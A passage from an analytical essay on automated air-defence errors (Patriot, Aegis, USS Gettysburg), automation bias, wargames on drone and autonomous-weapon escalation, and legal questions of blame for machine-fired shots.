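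The Patriot's error rate was high as a share of its shootdowns but very low as a share of coalition flights. Patriots destroyed nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, so two of their eleven shootdowns were mistakes. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory called this 18 per cent rate unacceptable. *Army of None* also counts the F-16 incident and gets three in twelve, or 25 per cent. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the same period, so Patriots shot down one coalition aircraft for every 20,500 sorties.

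Both figures can be right because there were so few real missiles. If the computers had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, the crews' screens would have shown about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. Nearly a third of the apparent missiles would have been friendly aircraft, and *p* in the threshold model would have been about 0.69. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles, the same error rate would have given a *p* above 0.99.

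The Army sent its Patriots to Iraq expecting heavy missile attacks, according to Brookings, and automatic firing would have made more sense in such a war. But nearly everything in the sky was friendly. A pre-set engagement rule can therefore become dangerous when the air traffic differs from what the people who wrote it expected, even if the rule and the machine stay the same.

SpaceNews reported that a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had concluded that Patriot had too much autonomy and that operators should have had a larger role in choosing targets. The task force also criticised poor identification equipment and the lack of any way to combine Patriot's data with data from other sensors. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the task force as writing that the identification problem was "not exactly a surprise". Testers had already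 seen Patriot classify aircraft as anti-radiation missiles, but the Army had not corrected the fault or told crews about it in training.

Britain decided to check every aircraft's transponder by radio after take-off and to add a cockpit warning of transponder failure to the Tornado. By 2020 the US Army's manual, as quoted by Brookings, allowed crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, but they would typically use automatic mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles. The manual-mode rule protects an aircraft only if the computer recognises it as an aircraft. If the computer again mistook a Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, it would place the jet among the targets typically engaged in automatic mode.

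### Automation bias

People who work with automated systems tend to accept the output without checking it, even when they have the means and the duty to check, which psychologists call automation bias. Army investigators found that the Patriot units had a culture of "trusting the system without question", and Army researchers wrote that the operators had in effect ceded control to the machine. The British board attributed this to the Army's training, which taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and gave them little practice in recognising false alarms.

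Some of this trust was reasonable. Most of the missiles the computers reported in Iraq were real, and a crew that disbelieved a real one might not survive. The lieutenant in the Tornado case asked the other batteries before accepting the computer's report, but she had no other source of information good enough to contradict it.

A supervisor can stop a bad shot only if they have information the machine lacks, or interpret the same data better, and act in time. In the invented example above, nine of the thirteen apparent missiles are real and four are friendly aircraft. A supervisor who cannot tell them apart can make the system fire less often without making it more accurate. Vetoing one shot in four as a precaution would, on average, save one aircraft and let through about two missiles.

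Even with better information, the supervisor has a hard job. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the 2003 incidents for the Army, wrote that people are "very poor" at monitoring an automated system and stepping in when it goes wrong. A Patriot operator may watch a screen for weeks while nothing happens, then have only seconds to decide whether the computer is wrong this time.

If a confused operator does nothing, the system will not fire in manual mode but can still fire in automatic mode. Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) adds that the damage depends on how long a fault lasts before someone corrects it. An operator who has to approve each shot can stop after the first mistake, but a system that fires by itself may fire several times before anyone realises something is wrong.

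Aegis crews avoid part of the problem by making most of their decisions early. The captain chooses the conditions in port, tests them on arrival and normally sails with none of them active. Captain Pete Galluch, who ran the Navy's Aegis training centre, told Scharre that he was comfortable going months with none active. A captain who decides in advance that the threat doesn't justify Auto-Special has enough time to think it over, unlike a sailor with a hand on the key as a track closes in.

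### USS Gettysburg

In 1988, the crew of USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, decided to fire on an Iranian airliner. Nearly thirty years then passed without a similar accident, which *Army of None* credits to the Navy's training and discipline. It also warns that crews gain most of their experience in peacetime and may face situations in war that they have never practised.

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two US Navy F/A-18s that were about to land on the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Both crew members of the first jet ejected moments before the missile struck and survived. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target. The Gettysburg also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles launched by Yemen's Houthis, whom the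 carrier's aircraft had just bombed.

The Navy released its investigation a year later, with many of the conclusions blacked out. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the investigation describes the captain's decision to shoot as wrong given all the information available, so Aegis evidently did not fire by itself. But faulty equipment helped mislead the captain. The table separates equipment faults from human actions, using The War Zone's account and Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

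| | Equipment faults | Human decisions and failures |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder readings | The ship's equipment failed repeatedly, partly because of a software fault found on other ships too | Sailors did not report the failures properly, and those on watch believed the equipment was working |
| Link 16, the network that shares aircraft positions | Degraded for weeks, and down for about three hours that evening | The crew assumed it was working |
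| Radar | An early-warning aircraft overhead had radar trouble | The ship had reduced its own radar coverage while its helicopter landed |
| Knowledge of the flying programme | None reported | The ship took no part in planning the mission, and its crew thought all friendly aircraft had landed |
| Stopping the shots | None reported | Sailors missed or ignored calls to cease fire |

After the first missile, the mistake was obvious to the people in the air, and someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us." The whole attack took about one minute, but the battle watch captain, one of the officers who could have intervened, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. The supervisor's problem also arises, then, when people supervise other people.

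The Navy's own summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), mentions only human causes. It lists too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group, and too little "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that sailors did not challenge the captain's understanding of the situation firmly enough. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier. The Navy removed the cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, in January 2025, but it also spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, which suggests that it did not see him as the whole problem. Software faults can do wider harm than one captain's poor judgement because they can mislead crews across the fleet.

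The third contact in the invented rule is a jet whose reply the ship cannot read. If the Gettysburg had been using that rule in Auto-Special, and the jets had met the rule's other conditions, the computer could have fired at all three jets. A person's delay or doubt may have saved the last one, but the published accounts do not explain why the ship held fire.

### What automation prevented

Patriot's main task in 2003 was to protect coalition troops, and its crews did that well. They destroyed all nine ballistic missiles they engaged, and none of the nine harmed anyone on the ground. A US spokesperson told Arms Control Today that crews held fire at another six because they were going to land harmlessly (*Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*). The Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War* reports that a later Army history did not fully explain why the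 system had failed to target several others. The battery that killed the Tornado's crew made 45 per cent of the successful interceptions, which would be four of the nine.

The published totals do not separate automatic shots from those Patriot crews approved manually, so it is harder to say how many of the nine depended on automatic firing. Aegis better shows when automation is indispensable. In the drill Scharre timed, sailors working manually identified a simulated threat and launched at it in under a minute. Semi-Auto took less than half as long, and with Auto-Special active, the missile launched within a few seconds of the officer turning the key.

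The cruise missile in the table would reach the ship in 100 seconds, so a good crew could deal with it manually. If eight arrived together from different directions, a crew that needed 50 seconds per shot and could prepare only one at a time would take 400 seconds, and most of the missiles would hit the ship first. A computer that needed 5 seconds per shot would finish in 40. Real crews can overlap some of the work, but a watch has only ten or twelve people, who may also be directing fighters or fighting off small boats. Galluch preferred to keep a person in the process for one or two missiles and wanted automatic doctrine for an attack that would overwhelm the crew.

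Ships now come under attack often enough for pre-set firing rules to matter. The Houthis had tried to hit US Navy forces more than 200 times by the time of the Gettysburg incident. In the hours before it, the Truman's group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18F was downed by friendly fire as jets were about to land*. These figures do not show which shots were automatic, and four targets in several hours would not have required automatic fire.

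Automation can also prevent wrongful shots. The crew of the Vincennes misread accurate data from Aegis, and Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, argues in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) that better data processing might have prevented that shootdown. He also expects artificial intelligence to reduce misidentification in general. He notes that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties US forces inflicted in Afghanistan, and that people made most of those errors.

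Better software might have saved the Tornado, depending on the data it received. The aircraft's transponder was dead, so no program could have read a reply from it. But the Tornado was following the published speed and height procedure for returning to its base, and software programmed with that procedure could have counted this as evidence that the aircraft was friendly, as a well-informed officer would have. The Patriot of 2003 and Aegis doctrine both use conditions that people wrote and can read. A system that learns its own conditions from examples might weigh more signs at once, but a captain could not check it by reading a list of five tests, and *Army of None* warns that its users would find it harder to predict when it will fail.

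### Errors without a crisis

These errors killed three airmen but caused no crisis between governments. Two of the three aircraft shot down belonged to the country that fired, and Britain accepted the loss of the third as a mistake. The US Army gave the British board access to American witnesses and to the Tornado's wreckage and data recorder, and the board thanked it for its "excellent co-operation". The defence minister Ivor Caplin told Parliament in May 2004 that no single cause was to blame.

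This record is therefore good evidence of how automated air defences and their crews make mistakes, but very poor evidence of how a hostile government would respond to one. Britain could check the American explanation for itself, whereas a government that lost a jet to a rival's automatic battery would probably have to rely on the rival's account of what the computer had displayed.

The F-16 incident comes closest to showing how such a crisis could begin. One crew's radar tracked the wrong aircraft, and the pilot, who had good reason to feel threatened, destroyed the radar. Because both sides were American, the incident ended there. If the radar had been Russian and the jet Turkish, both governments would have had to decide how to respond to an attack that neither had ordered.

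## Wargames and survey experiments on uncrewed and autonomous systems

In a wargame, researchers can give similar groups of officers the same invented crisis and change one detail, such as whether a downed aircraft had a crew. Real shootdowns don't allow such a controlled comparison. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) used this method to test whether losing an uncrewed aircraft provokes a milder response than losing a crewed one, as Trump's cancelled strike on Iran suggests. Other researchers have used wargames to test whether autonomous weapons make a crisis harder to control.

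### Losing a drone or losing a crew

Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams. Each team acted as a planning cell at an American air operations centre and had 30 minutes to draft a response for a senior commander. In the scenario, Dakastan, an American ally, has a border dispute with neighbouring Katunia. A Katunian missile brings down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft in Dakastani airspace, and the wreckage falls in Katunia. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an MQ-1 Predator drone, and the other three that it was an MC-12 Liberty whose crew of four had died.

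None of the four drone teams recommended a military strike, but all three teams that had lost a crew did. Two of those three wanted to hit Katunian military facilities, and the third planned to attack any forces that obstructed the recovery of the bodies. The drone teams preferred diplomacy and shows of force. One moved its reconnaissance flights further from the border, and another wanted fighters to escort future drones, which would put crews back within range of Katunia's missiles.

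All three teams that lost a crewed aircraft recommended a strike, and none of the four that lost an uncrewed one did. If the type of aircraft made no difference, and the same three teams would have recommended a strike either way, the chance that random assignment would give exactly those three the crewed aircraft is 1 in 35, or about 3 per cent. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but seven teams are too few to show how large the effect would be among officers in general.

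The transcripts help explain the difference. An officer who had lost a drone joked, "Where do you bury the survivors?", whereas a colonel whose team had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off." Most of the discussion was less emotional and was about how to prevent another attack without starting a war. The loss still mattered to three of the four drone teams, which worried that a weak response would damage America's reputation.

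In the wargames, the shootdown of the crewed aircraft killed people, so either the deaths or the attack on a crewed aircraft could have angered players. Lin-Greenberg separated these possible causes in a survey of 158 US military officers by varying whether the pilot was killed, captured or rescued. The officers chose from five responses, ranging from no action to an airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

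Lin-Greenberg accepts that players may take more risks than they would in a real crisis because they know nobody will die if they recommend a strike. This affects both the drone teams and the teams that lost a crew, so the difference between the two groups is more trustworthy than the finding that every team that lost a crew wanted to strike.

Lin-Greenberg published these results in 2022 and restated the argument in a 2025 book. According to the MIT Security Studies Program's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, he writes in the book that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder" because states can send and lose them without risking a crew. Because the book is by the same researcher, it does not independently confirm the games. He has suggested repeating them with civilian officials and with players from other countries.

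### Comparing the games with real shootdowns

Lin-Greenberg reads the Global Hawk case as an example of the restraint he found. He cites the choice of a cyberattack over an airstrike and Trump's remark that the drone had no crew. Trump's decision fits the games well, but his advisers recommended a strike, which no drone team did.

The price of the aircraft may be part of the reason. The Predator in the game cost just over $4 million, and one player called it "a mostly disposable asset", while the Global Hawk cost about $130 million. Lin-Greenberg also expects restraint to weaken after repeated attacks. His players were dealing with a single aircraft, but by 20 June 2019 Iran had already fired at another American drone and, according to Washington, damaged several tankers.

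Governments that lost crewed aircraft have been more restrained than the players in Lin-Greenberg's wargames. Kennedy did not bomb the missile site that killed Major Anderson, and Russia did not attack Turkish territory after Turkey shot down its Su-24. In 1969 North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft, killing 31 people. Lin-Greenberg cites the large mobilisation that followed as evidence of how strongly governments react to a lost crew, but President Richard Nixon never ordered a strike.

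The players drafted a plan for a commander and did not have to approve it. General Taylor was in a similar position in 1962 when he wanted to attack the Cuban missile site the next day. The games may therefore be a better guide to what military planners will propose than to what a president will do. A rival's strength also matters, and Lin-Greenberg suggests varying it in future games.

He opens his article by comparing two Turkish shootdowns in 2015. Russia publicly ignored the first, of a drone in October, but bombed Turkish-backed rebels after the second, of the Su-24 a month later. He calls the drone Russian, though its nationality was uncertain at the time. That uncertainty supports another of his arguments, that a government can more easily stay silent about a lost machine than about a dead or captured pilot.

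### Milder responses, but possibly more shots

Commanders may shoot at drones more often if they expect a mild response. Lin-Greenberg tested this in a separate wargame and found that players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drone. An essay in The Forge calls this a moral hazard, meaning that people take more risks when they do not expect to bear the consequences. It argues that Russian commanders probably expected little response when one of their fighters harassed an American MQ-9 over the Black Sea in 2023 and collided with it.

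The total danger depends on how often someone fires as well as how often the other side retaliates. As a hypothetical example, suppose a neighbour shoots down one of a state's crewed patrol aircraft every ten years, with a 50 per cent chance of an airstrike in reply. That averages one airstrike every twenty years. If the state switches to drones, the neighbour might shoot one down every year, with a 10 per cent chance of an airstrike each time. Airstrikes would then come every ten years on average, twice as often as before, even though each shootdown is five times less likely to lead to one. Lin-Greenberg's main games measure only the chance of retaliation, so they cannot show whether drones make airstrikes more or less frequent overall.

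Drones may also tempt their owners to take risks they would avoid with crewed aircraft. In February 2018 Israel shot down an armed Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria, then bombed the airbase it had flown from. Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16 during that raid, and Israel then struck Syrian air defences and other military positions. According to The Forge, Iran would hardly have risked a crewed aircraft on such a flight, which is plausible but is an inference about Iranian motives. Israel both shot down the drone and escalated, a pattern Lin-Greenberg's main games could not capture because his players always represented the drone's owner.

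### RAND's game of machines

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a study by the American research organisation RAND, describes a wargame set in a future East Asia where China is the leading power and the United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to balance against it. Both sides have artificial intelligence and autonomous weapons. According to a summary by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, China left many battlefield decisions to machines but kept crews on its ships and submarines, while the Americans and Japanese kept people in charge of decisions and sent mostly uncrewed craft to the front.

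Early in the game, the United States and Japan held an exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, and set their ships' missile defences to fire without human approval. The Chinese players only watched. RAND found that players used such settings to signal resolve. An adversary cannot see which mode a ship's computer is in, so the setting, like a secret rule of engagement, is a weak signal unless the ship's government announces it.

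China's decision-support software then sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the American players. When the blockade failed, China began an unrestricted submarine campaign and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. The United States and Japan sent uncrewed aircraft to hunt the submarines, and China shot down some of the aircraft. The two allies decided this was unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine.

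These were the first deaths in the game. China replied with a large missile attack that damaged allied ships and caused casualties despite the fleets' missile defences. The fleets withdrew out of range and China declared victory. The American players said they would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers if the game had continued.

Yuna Wong, the study's lead author, recalled in a 2020 RAND interview, *The Serious Side of Gaming*, that the first deaths "really raised the temperature". The researchers had wondered beforehand whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring much. Something like that happened for a while, which agrees with Lin-Greenberg's results, but the uncrewed losses added up until one side killed people in response.

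RAND concluded that the speed of the autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, but the foundation's summary of the moves is better evidence of misunderstanding than of speed. The Americans could not tell what the one-ship blockade meant, and the Chinese players may have thought that sinking an empty ship was a low-risk step. The allied players themselves made the most consequential decision, which was to sink the crewed submarine. None of the turning points in the summary clearly involved a weapon firing by itself on a pre-set rule.

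RAND ran a single game without a comparison group, so nobody can tell whether the same players would have escalated as far with ordinary ships. The players also knew that the game was about autonomy, which may have encouraged them to hand decisions to machines. As War on the Rocks points out, part of the value of a game played only once or twice is in how and why the players make their choices. RAND's game identified a plausible way for a crisis to get out of control but could not measure how likely that was.

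A game that CNAS ran with the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, raised similar concerns. In it, China and the United States both brought large uncrewed forces to a crisis in the South China Sea. The expert players concluded that Washington should lead in writing rules to prevent collisions between uncrewed craft, even without China's agreement (Breaking Defense, 2024). One reason for concern, according to the same article, is that remote operators perceive much less than a crew on board would.

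### Experts write the rules for an automatic weapon

In a larger Hoover game, players chose the pre-set rules themselves. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports results from 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The sessions ran from August 2023 to November 2024, according to the game's archive record, *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024* (Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas).

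The players acted as senior American officials during a crisis near Taiwan. Boats of China's maritime militia, a force of fishing vessels that serves the state, were manoeuvring dangerously close to a US carrier group. The Navy had a new defence system that could choose targets and either fire by itself or wait for a person to fire. The teams recommended orders to the president, with options ranging from holding fire at all costs to automatic fire.

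Lamparth and colleagues told some teams that the system assessed threats correctly 70 to 85 per cent of the time, and told others 95 to 99 per cent. If it assessed 200 boats, the first version would get 30 to 60 of them wrong and the second 2 to 10. The stated accuracy had no statistically significant effect on the orders the teams recommended, and neither did how well the crew had trained on the system, which the experiment also varied.

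These results do not prove that the experts ignored accuracy. If 24 teams heard each version, the experiment had about a four-in-five chance of detecting a gap of 40 percentage points, such as 30 per cent of one group and 70 per cent of the other choosing automatic fire. It could easily have missed a gap of 15 points, which would still matter a great deal to a navy.

In the second part of the game, the president had authorised the system regardless of the team's advice. After three days and hundreds of incidents, a destroyer connected to it opened fire on militia boats and killed many of the people aboard. The researchers told every team that the weapon had not performed as intended. In one version, China then claimed control of the sea and air around Taiwan. In the other, it condemned the shooting and announced exercises, but withdrew its boats. Players chose differently depending on China's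 response.

Teams that were aggressive in the first part were aggressive again in the second 94 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for teams that started with de-escalatory choices. But the researchers counted many actions as aggressive, including gathering foreign intelligence and an order under which people would choose each target and fire. The 94 per cent therefore measures how consistent teams were, not how often experts wanted to attack China.

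Lamparth and colleagues also had three OpenAI language models play the same game by simulating whole teams. Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the team's choices. Those models are now several generations old, so this is weak evidence about current ones. But League and Dawson (2026), who simulated a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states with AI players, argue in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that nobody yet knows what makes such players escalate. Simulated players could provide thousands of games cheaply, but those games would help predict what officers will do only if the models behave like officers.

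### Does it matter whether a person or a machine fired?

A government that loses an aircraft to an automatic weapon might forgive the shot as a malfunction, or it might be angrier because the other side let a machine decide whether to kill its people. The experiments described here don't settle this, because none of them varied who or what fired.

| Experiment | People taking part | What varied | Whose side they took |
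|---|---|---|---|
| Dakastan wargames | 28, in 7 teams | Drone or crewed aircraft lost | The side that lost the aircraft |
| Officer survey | 158 | Drone or crewed aircraft; fate of the pilot | The side that lost the aircraft |
| RAND's East Asia game | One game | Nothing | Different sides |
| Hoover's Taiwan game | 214, in 48 teams | Accuracy, training, China's behaviour | The side whose weapon fired |

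Hoover's Taiwan game comes closest, but its players had to manage their own side's mistake rather than decide whether to forgive someone else's.

Surveys of citizens have examined related questions. In *Political Accountability and Autonomous Weapons* (2015), the political scientist James Igoe Walsh studied blame within the country that used the weapon. He found that people still held political and military leaders responsible when an autonomous weapon went wrong, but also blamed its designers and programmers. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation submitted in 2023, examined support for starting a war rather than for responding to a wrongful shot. It found that robotic weapons had no significant effect on Russians' support for a military intervention, while moral arguments had the most influence.

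In the real cases, Iran rejected the American explanation for the Vincennes shootdown, while Britain accepted the Russian one for the Black Sea incident. Whether a government accepts such an excuse may depend less on the weapon than on whether it wants to avoid a confrontation.

An experiment could test this by telling people that a foreign battery had shot down one of their country's aircraft, and varying whether an officer or a computer fired and whether the aircraft had a crew. Researchers would need nearly 400 people for each of the four versions, or about 1,550 in all, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall in support for retaliation from 50 to 40 per cent between any two versions. They could recruit that many citizens easily enough, and the answers would show how much public pressure a leader might face. But the leader would also have intelligence reports and military advice,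 and would know that people could die as a result of the decision.

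## Autonomous systems as strategic corporals

Until someone runs that experiment, predictions about how governments would react to a machine's shot rest largely on analogy. Hilliker, a US Navy officer, compared an armed robot to Krulak's corporal in 2010, when American forces were fighting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan. His "new breed of corporal" carries a weapon and runs a program that decides, without human approval, whether to fire. He expected such a robot to eventually kill a civilian or a friendly soldier, and he thought reporters and enemy propagandists would publicize the death far more than if a person had made the same mistake.

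Hilliker's best example is a South African anti-aircraft gun that malfunctioned during a live-fire exercise in 2007. Its operators could not stop it, and it kept firing until its magazine was empty, killing nine people and wounding 14. His other main example is weaker because he blamed Aegis for identifying Iran Air flight 655 as a fighter, when the crew had misread accurate data.

He advised commanders to use autonomous weapons in total war, where saving their own soldiers would matter more than bad publicity, and to keep people in charge when fighting insurgents. Like Krulak, he was thinking of a campaign's reputation, but a shot can also do damage by starting a crisis between governments.

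### Four ways to worsen a crisis

*Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, which Nathan Leys wrote at Yale Law School in 2020, defines a crisis as a period when rival states step up their military activity but neither has yet attacked. Leys describes four problems that autonomous weapons could cause in a crisis.

Leys begins with false alarms, such as one in the 1950s when an American early-warning system reported a flock of geese as a Soviet attack and someone had the sense not to respond. He doubts that a soldier today would always have time to check, or would trust their own judgement over the computer's. In 2003, Patriot batteries mistook aircraft for missiles. If the batteries had been beside a disputed border in peacetime, those aircraft could have been a rival's routine patrol.

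Someone may also cause a false alarm on purpose by feeding a weapon the signals that make it fire, which is called spoofing. Israel's Harpy drone searches for radars and dives into them, so a militant group could switch on a radar on a school roof to draw an attack. The dive would destroy the drone's record of why it attacked. In a crisis between two states, a third party that wanted a war could imitate a missile battery's radar near the border. An enemy can provoke people too, but has to guess how each of them will react, whereas every copy of a program reacts the same way.

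Leys's third worry is that two automatic systems will provoke each other into escalating. Two booksellers' pricing programs once raised the price of a textbook about flies to $23.7 million on Amazon, because one always charged slightly less than the other, which always charged about 27 per cent more than the first. Weapons could get into a similar loop. Suppose a patrol drone is programmed to approach and identify any unit that points a fire-control radar at it. A battery across the border points its radar at any craft within 20 km and fires if the craft then comes within 10 km. Each rule looks reasonable, but a drone that strays within 20 km will fly into the firing zone. At 100 metres a second this takes 100 seconds, which gives officers on either side little time to work out what is happening.

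Neither machine in this example needs artificial intelligence, but Leys expects systems that learn their own tactics to be harder to predict. He cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go only by playing itself. It won 100 games to none against an earlier version trained on human games, using strategies that experts had not seen before. Leys knew of no case in which rival weapons had triggered each other, so this remains the most speculative of his four problems.

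The last problem is that forces may keep fighting after the politics has changed. British troops attacked New Orleans in January 1815, two weeks after negotiators in Europe had signed a peace treaty, because the news had not crossed the Atlantic. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, Leys (2018) imagined a modern version. The United States sends autonomous submarines to sink Chinese warships, and each side then destroys the other's satellites. Two weeks later there is a ceasefire, but the news has not reached one of the submarines, which sinks a Chinese cruiser. American officials have to admit that they cannot call the submarines off, and China abandons the talks.

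### A soldier's judgement and a program's

Soldiers can consider circumstances that their orders do not cover. On 27 October 1962 the crew of the Soviet submarine B-59 had been out of contact with Moscow for two days. The temperature aboard had reached 45°C, and American practice depth charges were exploding nearby. Vasili Arkhipov, an officer aboard, refused to agree to fire the nuclear torpedo because he did not believe the Americans were attacking. If a program had been set to treat nearby explosions as an attack, its condition for firing would have been met.

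But soldiers often judge politics badly. On the same day, Grechko and Garbuz ordered the shootdown of the U-2 over Cuba without knowing how close their government was to an agreement. They had a command centre, a telephone and more than an hour to think, none of which Arkhipov had. Human judgement gives a government some chance of restraint that a fixed rule does not, but nobody can predict which officers will show it.

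Programmers can make a machine do something like hesitate by having it alert a person when a contact looks odd, as the hypothetical Aegis rule did with the airliner, but they have to define "odd" beforehand. The Tornado matched the Patriot's criteria for a missile, so the computer had nothing odd to report. A person can feel uneasy about a contact that meets every criterion, though the lieutenant asked other batteries about the Tornado and still fired.

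Flight 752 supports the case for autonomous weapons. The Iranian operator tried to ask for permission to fire, could not get through, and fired anyway, against his procedures. A machine programmed with those procedures would have held fire. Machines also don't tire or panic, and the investigation into the Vincennes found that stress had helped to mislead its crew.

In a footnote to his 2018 article, Leys argues that commanders can foresee how their soldiers will interpret rules of engagement better than they can predict what an autonomous weapon will do. This is plausible for a system that learned its behaviour from examples, but less so for one that applies a list of five written tests, which a captain can read and try out in advance. Soldiers can be unpredictable too, as the two Russian pilots over the Black Sea were.

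### Blame and excuses

An Iranian court imprisoned the commander of the battery that shot down flight 752, and the US Navy removed the captain of the Gettysburg. Punishing an officer may make the next one more careful, and it can help show another government that the shot was not official policy. Punishing a machine can do neither, so a state has to blame the people behind it or the manufacturer, or call the shot an accident.

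The law gives a state little protection for an honest mistake. Leys reads the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in Nicaragua's case against the United States as requiring that force in self-defence respond to an armed attack that really occurred. He expects some governments to argue instead that an autonomous weapon's shot was not an act of the state, perhaps because someone had hacked the weapon.

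He also finds an odd gap in the law. The court held that a state commits an armed attack when it sends armed bands into another country, but not when it only supplies them with weapons. If judges classed autonomous weapons as weapons and not as fighters, a state hit by a machine that no commander had directly ordered to fire might have no right to use force in response. Leys accepts that people will doubt this. A government that had just lost a pilot would probably ignore the argument, but one looking for a reason to hold back could use it.

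Leys thinks blaming a malfunction could end some crises, because it leaves no one to blame and so no one to retaliate against. In another of his 2018 scenarios, a Russian battery shoots down a Turkish jet carrying politicians. Russia says its automatic targeting system may have failed, and nobody can check. The United States, which does not want to fight Russia on Turkey's behalf, can treat the shot as an accident and call for inspections.

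Britain did much the same when it accepted that a Russian missile had been released by a "technical malfunction". But a government can also use this excuse for a deliberate shot. If half of all claimed malfunctions are really deliberate attacks, even honest governments will struggle to be believed. Paying compensation makes the excuse more convincing because it costs the government money. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed that states pay for such harm without having to accept moral blame. The United States did something similar for the victims of flight 655, but only after eight years.

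### Ten thousand contacts

A corporal may never meet a foreign aircraft at a tense border, but a network of automatic batteries could assess thousands of contacts. If its software wrongly engages one contact in 10,000, and each error is independent of the others, the chance of at least one wrongful engagement in 10,000 contacts is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63 per cent. The chance would be the same for soldiers who had the same error rate and assessed as many contacts.

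However, the errors of identical machines may not be independent. Suppose 100 batteries share a fault, and each assesses 100 contacts. The fault has a one in 100 chance of appearing while they do so, perhaps because transponder codes change. If it appears, each battery fires at one harmless aircraft. The average error rate is still one in 10,000.

| | Independent errors | One fault in every copy |
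|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrongful shots | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one | 63% | 1% |
| Likely number, if there are any | 1 or 2 | 100 |

The shared fault usually has no effect, which makes it look safer. But governments have often explained away or forgiven single shots, while 100 shots along a border in one morning would look like the start of a war. The country fired on might well retaliate before anyone found the fault.

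Testing is much better at revealing independent errors than errors with a shared, rare cause. If errors are independent, testers need about 30,000 contacts without a mistake to be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below one in 10,000. But when the mistakes come from one rare condition, even a million contacts will not reveal them unless that condition occurs. Once engineers find a fault, however, they can correct every copy within days, faster than any army could retrain all its corporals.

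People also make the same errors when they share orders or expectations. All the Turkish pilots flew under one directive, and the Soviet commanders who attacked the Korean airliner all seem to have expected a spy plane. But Rogers and Carlson watched the same Airbus under the same navy's rules and reached opposite conclusions, whereas two copies of a program with the same data would normally agree.

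### The case for the machine

An uncrewed machine can hold fire without putting a crew at risk. Hilliker quotes a soldier who operated an armed ground robot and said it "would like you to shoot at it", because that would identify the shooter as a valid target. In the threshold model, the loss *L* from wrongly holding fire becomes very small. With the capital's earlier value of 36 for the harm of a wrongful shot, cutting *L* from 9 to 1 raises the required certainty from 80 to 97 per cent. If hitting the right target also causes crisis harm above 1, the machine should not fire at any level of certainty.

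Leys turns this into a rule that a swarm of drones should not fire in anticipation of an attack unless human life is in danger. If a missile battery locks its radar onto the swarm and is likely to destroy 5 to 10 per cent of it, the drones may dodge but must not attack the battery until a missile has exploded. The rule would prevent some mistaken shots, and the loss of a few drones would be better evidence of an attack than a radar signal.

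The exception for human life covers most of the relevant automatic weapons. Patriot guards troops and Aegis guards crewed ships, so their *L* is as high as it would be for a human gunner. Patrol drones have a lower *L* and can wait, but a rival that knows they will wait may shoot them down more often, a moral hazard suggested by Lin-Greenberg's games.

Defenders of autonomous weapons can also point out that people caused most of the known crises. In at least seven of the eight engagements compared earlier, someone chose to fire, and the eighth, the missile over the Black Sea, was probably a pilot's misunderstanding. These cases are little help in judging whether people or machines are safer, because machines have hardly ever had authority to fire at a rival's aircraft in peacetime. The records of Patriot and Aegis are more useful, and they mostly show people and machines making mistakes together.

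A more persuasive argument is that machines can follow stricter rules than governments can reliably impose on people. The people who fired on the U-2, flight 752 and the RC-135 all lacked authority to do so, and a machine that worked properly would not have exceeded its authority. It also would have had no reason to shoot just to prove that it could hit the target, which Iranian sources gave as a motive for destroying the Global Hawk.

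### The author of the rule

In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) argues that people always control autonomous weapons because they design them, give them missions, and choose when and where to use them. He thinks the debate has focused too much on the last moments before a strike and should look at everything people decide beforehand.

This is a useful way to identify who is responsible, but as a definition of control it is so broad that every weapon would meet it, even a mine that explodes ten years after someone chose where to lay it. Control during a crisis depends on whether people can still change what the weapon will do.

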